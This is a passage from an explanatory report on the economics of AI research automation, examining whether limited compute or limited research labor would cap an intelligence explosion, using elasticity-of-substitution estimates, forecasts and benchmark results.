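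### More compute with the same researchers

Brute force is the reverse case, in which compute grows and human insight doesn't. With equal weights, the formula treats the two inputs alike, so the same ceilings apply. This use of the formula and the figures derived from it here are this report's, not Davidson's.

With ρ at −0.2, progress would become 26 times as fast if compute grew fivefold a year for ten years and labor stayed fixed. Another ten years of the same growth would raise that to just under 32 times. With ρ at 0, the first ten years would make progress about 3,000 times as fast.

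A company might also replace researchers with compute. If ρ is −0.2, a company that halves its research labor needs 2.2 times the compute to keep progress at the same pace, and one that cuts labor to a tenth needs 81 times. Below one thirty-second of the original labor, no amount of compute is enough. If ρ is 0.5, four times the compute would maintain the pace with no researchers.

The ceilings also depend on the weights. If a company spends efficiently, an input's weight equals its share of spending, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. With weights of one third for labor and two thirds for compute, and ρ kept at −0.2, unlimited compute would speed up progress 243 times, but unlimited labor only 7.6 times. So the ceiling could be low for AI researchers with too few chips but high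 for a company with plenty of chips and too few ideas.

However, labor isn't quite the same as insight. Holding L fixed means that people keep having ideas at the same rate. If they stopped having ideas, L would be zero, and no amount of compute would produce progress unless the inputs were substitutes.

### Four companies and two opposite answers

Oberfield and Raval (2014) estimated the elasticity of substitution (σ) between capital and labor in factories at about 0.7. In *Estimating the Substitutability between Compute and Cognitive Labor in AI Research*, an early version of their study, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu questioned whether this estimate carries over to AI research. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) instead used 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company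 in one year.

Their method relies on prices. A company that wants the most research for its money will buy more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to wages, and how much more it buys depends on σ. If w is the wage and r the price of compute, the formula above implies

ln(K/L) = constant + σ × ln(w/r).

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor (σ) at 2.58, which makes the two inputs strong substitutes. At that elasticity, a company uses about six times as much compute per employee when the price of compute halves relative to wages.

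They then tried a version in which research depends on the number of experiments near the size of the company's largest models, instead of on raw compute. That number is

E = x × K / T,

where T is the compute used for training runs and x allows for learning from smaller experiments. If researchers can extrapolate from trials a thousandth of full size, x is 1,000. This time the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labor achieves nothing without more experiments.

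The answers differ because the two prices moved in opposite directions relative to wages. A unit of compute became much cheaper, and companies shifted their spending towards it, which suggests that compute can replace labour. But training runs grew so quickly that a near-frontier-scale experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Companies still shifted their spending towards experiments, which suggests that they couldn't manage without them. Which answer is right depends on whether small trials are informative enough, and they may not always be, because some improvements depend on scale.

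The data are too weak to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no record of research compute over time, so they assumed, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year. Getting the ratio wrong would not matter if the true ratio stayed constant. But a constant ratio also means that K/T never changes, so the second version effectively assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments stayed the same for a decade. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a very different split of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, 90% for experiments and 10% for final training runs, though the two sources may define these categories differently.

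The first estimate is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu used another method. They describe their robustness checks as qualitatively similar, but a value below 1 means the inputs are complements rather than substitutes. With equal weights on the inputs, 0.89 implies that research can reach at most about 325 times its current pace. The standard error is 0.10, so the true value could easily be 1 or slightly more, in which case there would be no ceiling.

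A commenter on *Estimating the Substitutability between Compute and Cognitive Labor in AI Research* raised other difficulties. The main burden of hiring may be the time managers spend on new staff, which wages don't capture. Companies may also buy compute to serve customers, or stockpile it for later. The commenter suggested that the elasticity may change as the industry grows, and Whitfill agreed that it might. AI research could then speed up for a while and stall once compute and labor became complements.

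### Epoch AI's ceiling and Davidson's doubts

Epoch AI expects compute to limit progress because machine learning relies on experiments. Its *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* says that experiments probably play a big role in making AI systems more efficient, and that better software may not greatly reduce the compute these experiments need. In a later post that Davidson quotes, Epoch AI says it knows of no good estimate of σ for AI research and uses the factory figure of 0.7 instead. At that value, a software-only acceleration would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson calculates that the same value caps progress at about six times today's pace.

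Davidson gives several reasons to expect a higher ceiling:

- The factory studies cover cases in which the ratio of labor to capital varied by about a factor of two, while AI labor could grow by many orders of magnitude.
- Estimates over longer periods tend to find higher elasticities, perhaps because companies reorganise to make use of whatever is plentiful.
- Better algorithms let researchers run more experiments on the same chips.
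- Researchers need only one route to better AI that avoids the bottleneck, such as designing better experiments or learning from smaller ones.

He also points out that factory studies measure the effect of more workers, not smarter ones. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. If that is roughly right, good judgment is worth a great deal of compute. With equal weights and ρ at 0, a company would need 36 times the compute for the same gain. With ρ at −0.2 it would need 100 times, and at −0.4 no amount of compute would be enough.

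Davidson's most direct argument is that abundant labor could improve experiments so much that a maximum speed below ten times today's is implausible. He concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He bases this estimate on conversations with researchers and his own judgment, because nobody has run AI research with unlimited labor. He sees a 10 to 40% chance that, despite compute limits, software improvements will increase effective training compute at least 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware.

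A commenter on Davidson's post made a stronger argument from the field's history. Compute for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, while the labor on leading AI research had grown by three or four. Suppose ρ were −0.4 and the two inputs had been in balance at the start. By now, 1% more compute would speed up progress by only about 0.01 to 0.025%, and companies would have little reason to keep buying more, yet they have kept doing so. Davidson accepted this as evidence against low values of ρ, but noted that it is weaker evidence if what matters is the number of near-frontier experiments, which has grown far less.

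The argument closest to the question of brute force comes from the same exchange. The commenter imagined a company with OpenAI's computers, staffed by aliens who think ten times more slowly and whose best researcher is no better than OpenAI's median one. If near-frontier experiments and labor were strong complements, the aliens would already have more compute than they could use, and extra chips would not help them. Davidson found that hard to believe. He replied that the aliens could search automatically over architectures or run all their experiments at large scale, and that evolution had made progress with almost no thinking. He is probably right that extra compute would help them, but how much depends on how common good methods are in the space they search.

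### Experiments that could separate the inputs

Compute and the number of researchers have mostly grown together, so it is hard to tell from past data how much each contributed. Suppose that compute, the number of researchers and algorithmic efficiency all triple every year, roughly as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes the period after 2022. The efficiency gains could come entirely from compute, entirely from researchers, or half from each. All three explanations would fit the data equally well, and their predictions would differ only once one input stopped growing.

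Forecasters can therefore make very different assumptions. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats experimental compute as the only input to better algorithms, partly because this simplifies the model. A more recent paper by Karthik Tadepalli leaves out experimental compute and counts only the thinking that people and AI systems do.

The best evidence would come from a company that gave its teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute and then compared their progress. Whitfill and Wu said in 2025 that they planned to run randomized trials. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests replacing some of the human labor with AI labor to cut costs. A still cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

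Doubling an input may not be informative enough, though. With equal weights, doubling compute speeds up progress by 40% if ρ is −0.2 and by 41% if ρ is 0. No survey could detect that difference, and few trials could. Yet if ρ is −0.2, adding compute alone can never make progress more than 32 times as fast, whereas there is no such limit if ρ is 0. With a thousand times the compute, progress would be 10 times as fast in the first case and 32 times as fast in the second. A useful trial would have to vary the ratio of compute to labor by a very large factor, perhaps by giving some teams far less compute than usual.

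*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies track compute's share of their research spending, which they could easily calculate from records they already keep for budgets and taxes. A rising share would suggest that compute was replacing human work, but the share could also rise because experiments had to get bigger.

### Scarce ideas or scarce experiments

In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who left to start Safe Superintelligence, argued that ideas had become the scarce input. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said the field was now returning to research with much bigger computers. He said that there were more companies than ideas, and that testing a new idea often takes far less than the largest available computer. The original Transformer experiments, for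 example, used at most 64 graphics processors.

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports interviews with other AI researchers, who expected compute for experiments to be a bottleneck even if AI labor became abundant. They thought progress might still be 2 to 20 times faster, because AI systems could choose and design experiments better.

Both sides could be right, since complements can be scarce at the same time. Davidson notes that companies pay very high salaries for top researchers and that those researchers keep asking for more compute, so neither input seems to be in surplus. Sutskever is also talking about new principles, while much of the compute goes to refining existing methods. A company can therefore lack enough chips to refine its methods while also being short of ideas for new principles.

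Good judgment can replace some experiments, and *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how many. It gave AI models eight research tasks, each with up to 40 hours on one graphics processor. The model being tested only chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate coding agent did the programming in every run. Models were compared with the best attempt by a human expert on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a compute multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning that it needed less than half the expert's compute to reach the same score. That advantage is only 1.2 bits, but it is measured against experts who already had good judgment.

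The multiplier for leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the experts, ignoring compute, had doubled only every 14.6 months, and that growth was not accelerating. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick, reliable feedback, so their results may overstate how well the models would judge problems where feedback is slower or less reliable.

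A company can't necessarily match this gain by buying 2.3 times as many machines, because extra machines don't add rounds of learning from results. Limits on parallel work could delay a runaway acceleration even after AI systems have taken over the research, according to a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

### Compute that does the thinking

The ceiling on brute force assumes that compute can buy only experiments. But AI systems that do research run on compute too, so a company can also use its chips to increase L. Whitfill and Wu write research labor as

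L = H + A × M / c,

where H is human labor, M is the compute used to run AI researchers, A is the efficiency of the algorithms, and c is the compute needed at the outset to match one person. If AI researchers really were as good as people, doubling all compute would come close to doubling both inputs once they outnumbered the humans, and fixed human insight would stop being a limit.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* quotes OpenAI as saying in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. But the returns to this kind of spending can flatten quickly. In an experiment by METR, which evaluates AI systems, agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found the first improvements cheaply, then mostly stopped improving after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept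 finding speedups at a cost of roughly $2,500 for each 1%. The agents' result comes from a single run, so other tasks or newer models could give a different one.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also estimates whether AI systems already help enough for progress to accelerate without more chips or people. Whitfill and Wu co-wrote the paper, which describes their earlier findings on substitution as inconclusive. It therefore bases its estimate on how much research productivity rises with each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (a single score combining many benchmarks) instead of choosing a value for σ.

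Algorithmic progress accelerates if each point added to a model's score raises research productivity by more than 15%. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points, and on past trends another doubling takes about twice the research effort. At 15% a point, 4.5 points roughly double the research effort, which is just enough to keep the pace steady. Anthropic's staff reported being about four times as productive with a model generation that scored 16 points higher than the one available in early 2025, which comes to 9% a point. At that rate, 4.5 points raise research effort only about 1.5-fold. Self-reported gains are also likely to be too high, so the true figure could be well below 9%, although it seems to be rising.

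Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reached a more finely balanced result in late October. He divides research into tasks that AI systems can do and tasks that only people can do, and treats the tasks as complements with an elasticity of 0.61. That figure comes from an economic model of automation, since nobody has measured it for AI research. If h is the share of tasks that only people can do, then even unlimited compute for AI researchers can't make research more than

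h^(−1/(1 − 0.61))

times as productive as the people would be alone. When people have to do half the tasks, the ceiling is about six times. When they have to do a tenth, it is about 370 times. So the limit set by human insight depends mostly on how much of the work still needs a human, and it can rise quickly. Tadepalli estimates that every doubling in the length of the tasks AI systems can complete removes about 60% of the remaining human-only work, which would raise the ceiling about tenfold. This assumes that a task's length determines whether an AI system can do it. Choosing a research direction may be hard for reasons that have little to do with how long it takes.

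Approaching a high ceiling requires enough AI labor, so AI systems also have to get cheaper to run. Tadepalli simulated 200,000 combinations of plausible values and found a self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of them, a figure he warns against reading as a probability. In 80% of the simulations, efficiency was a tighter constraint than the share of tasks AI systems could do. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with only 2% for knowing the elasticity.

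But that 2% refers to substitution between research tasks, in a model that leaves out compute for experiments. If Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is right, and progress needs a matching number of near-frontier experiments, even vast numbers of AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for results.
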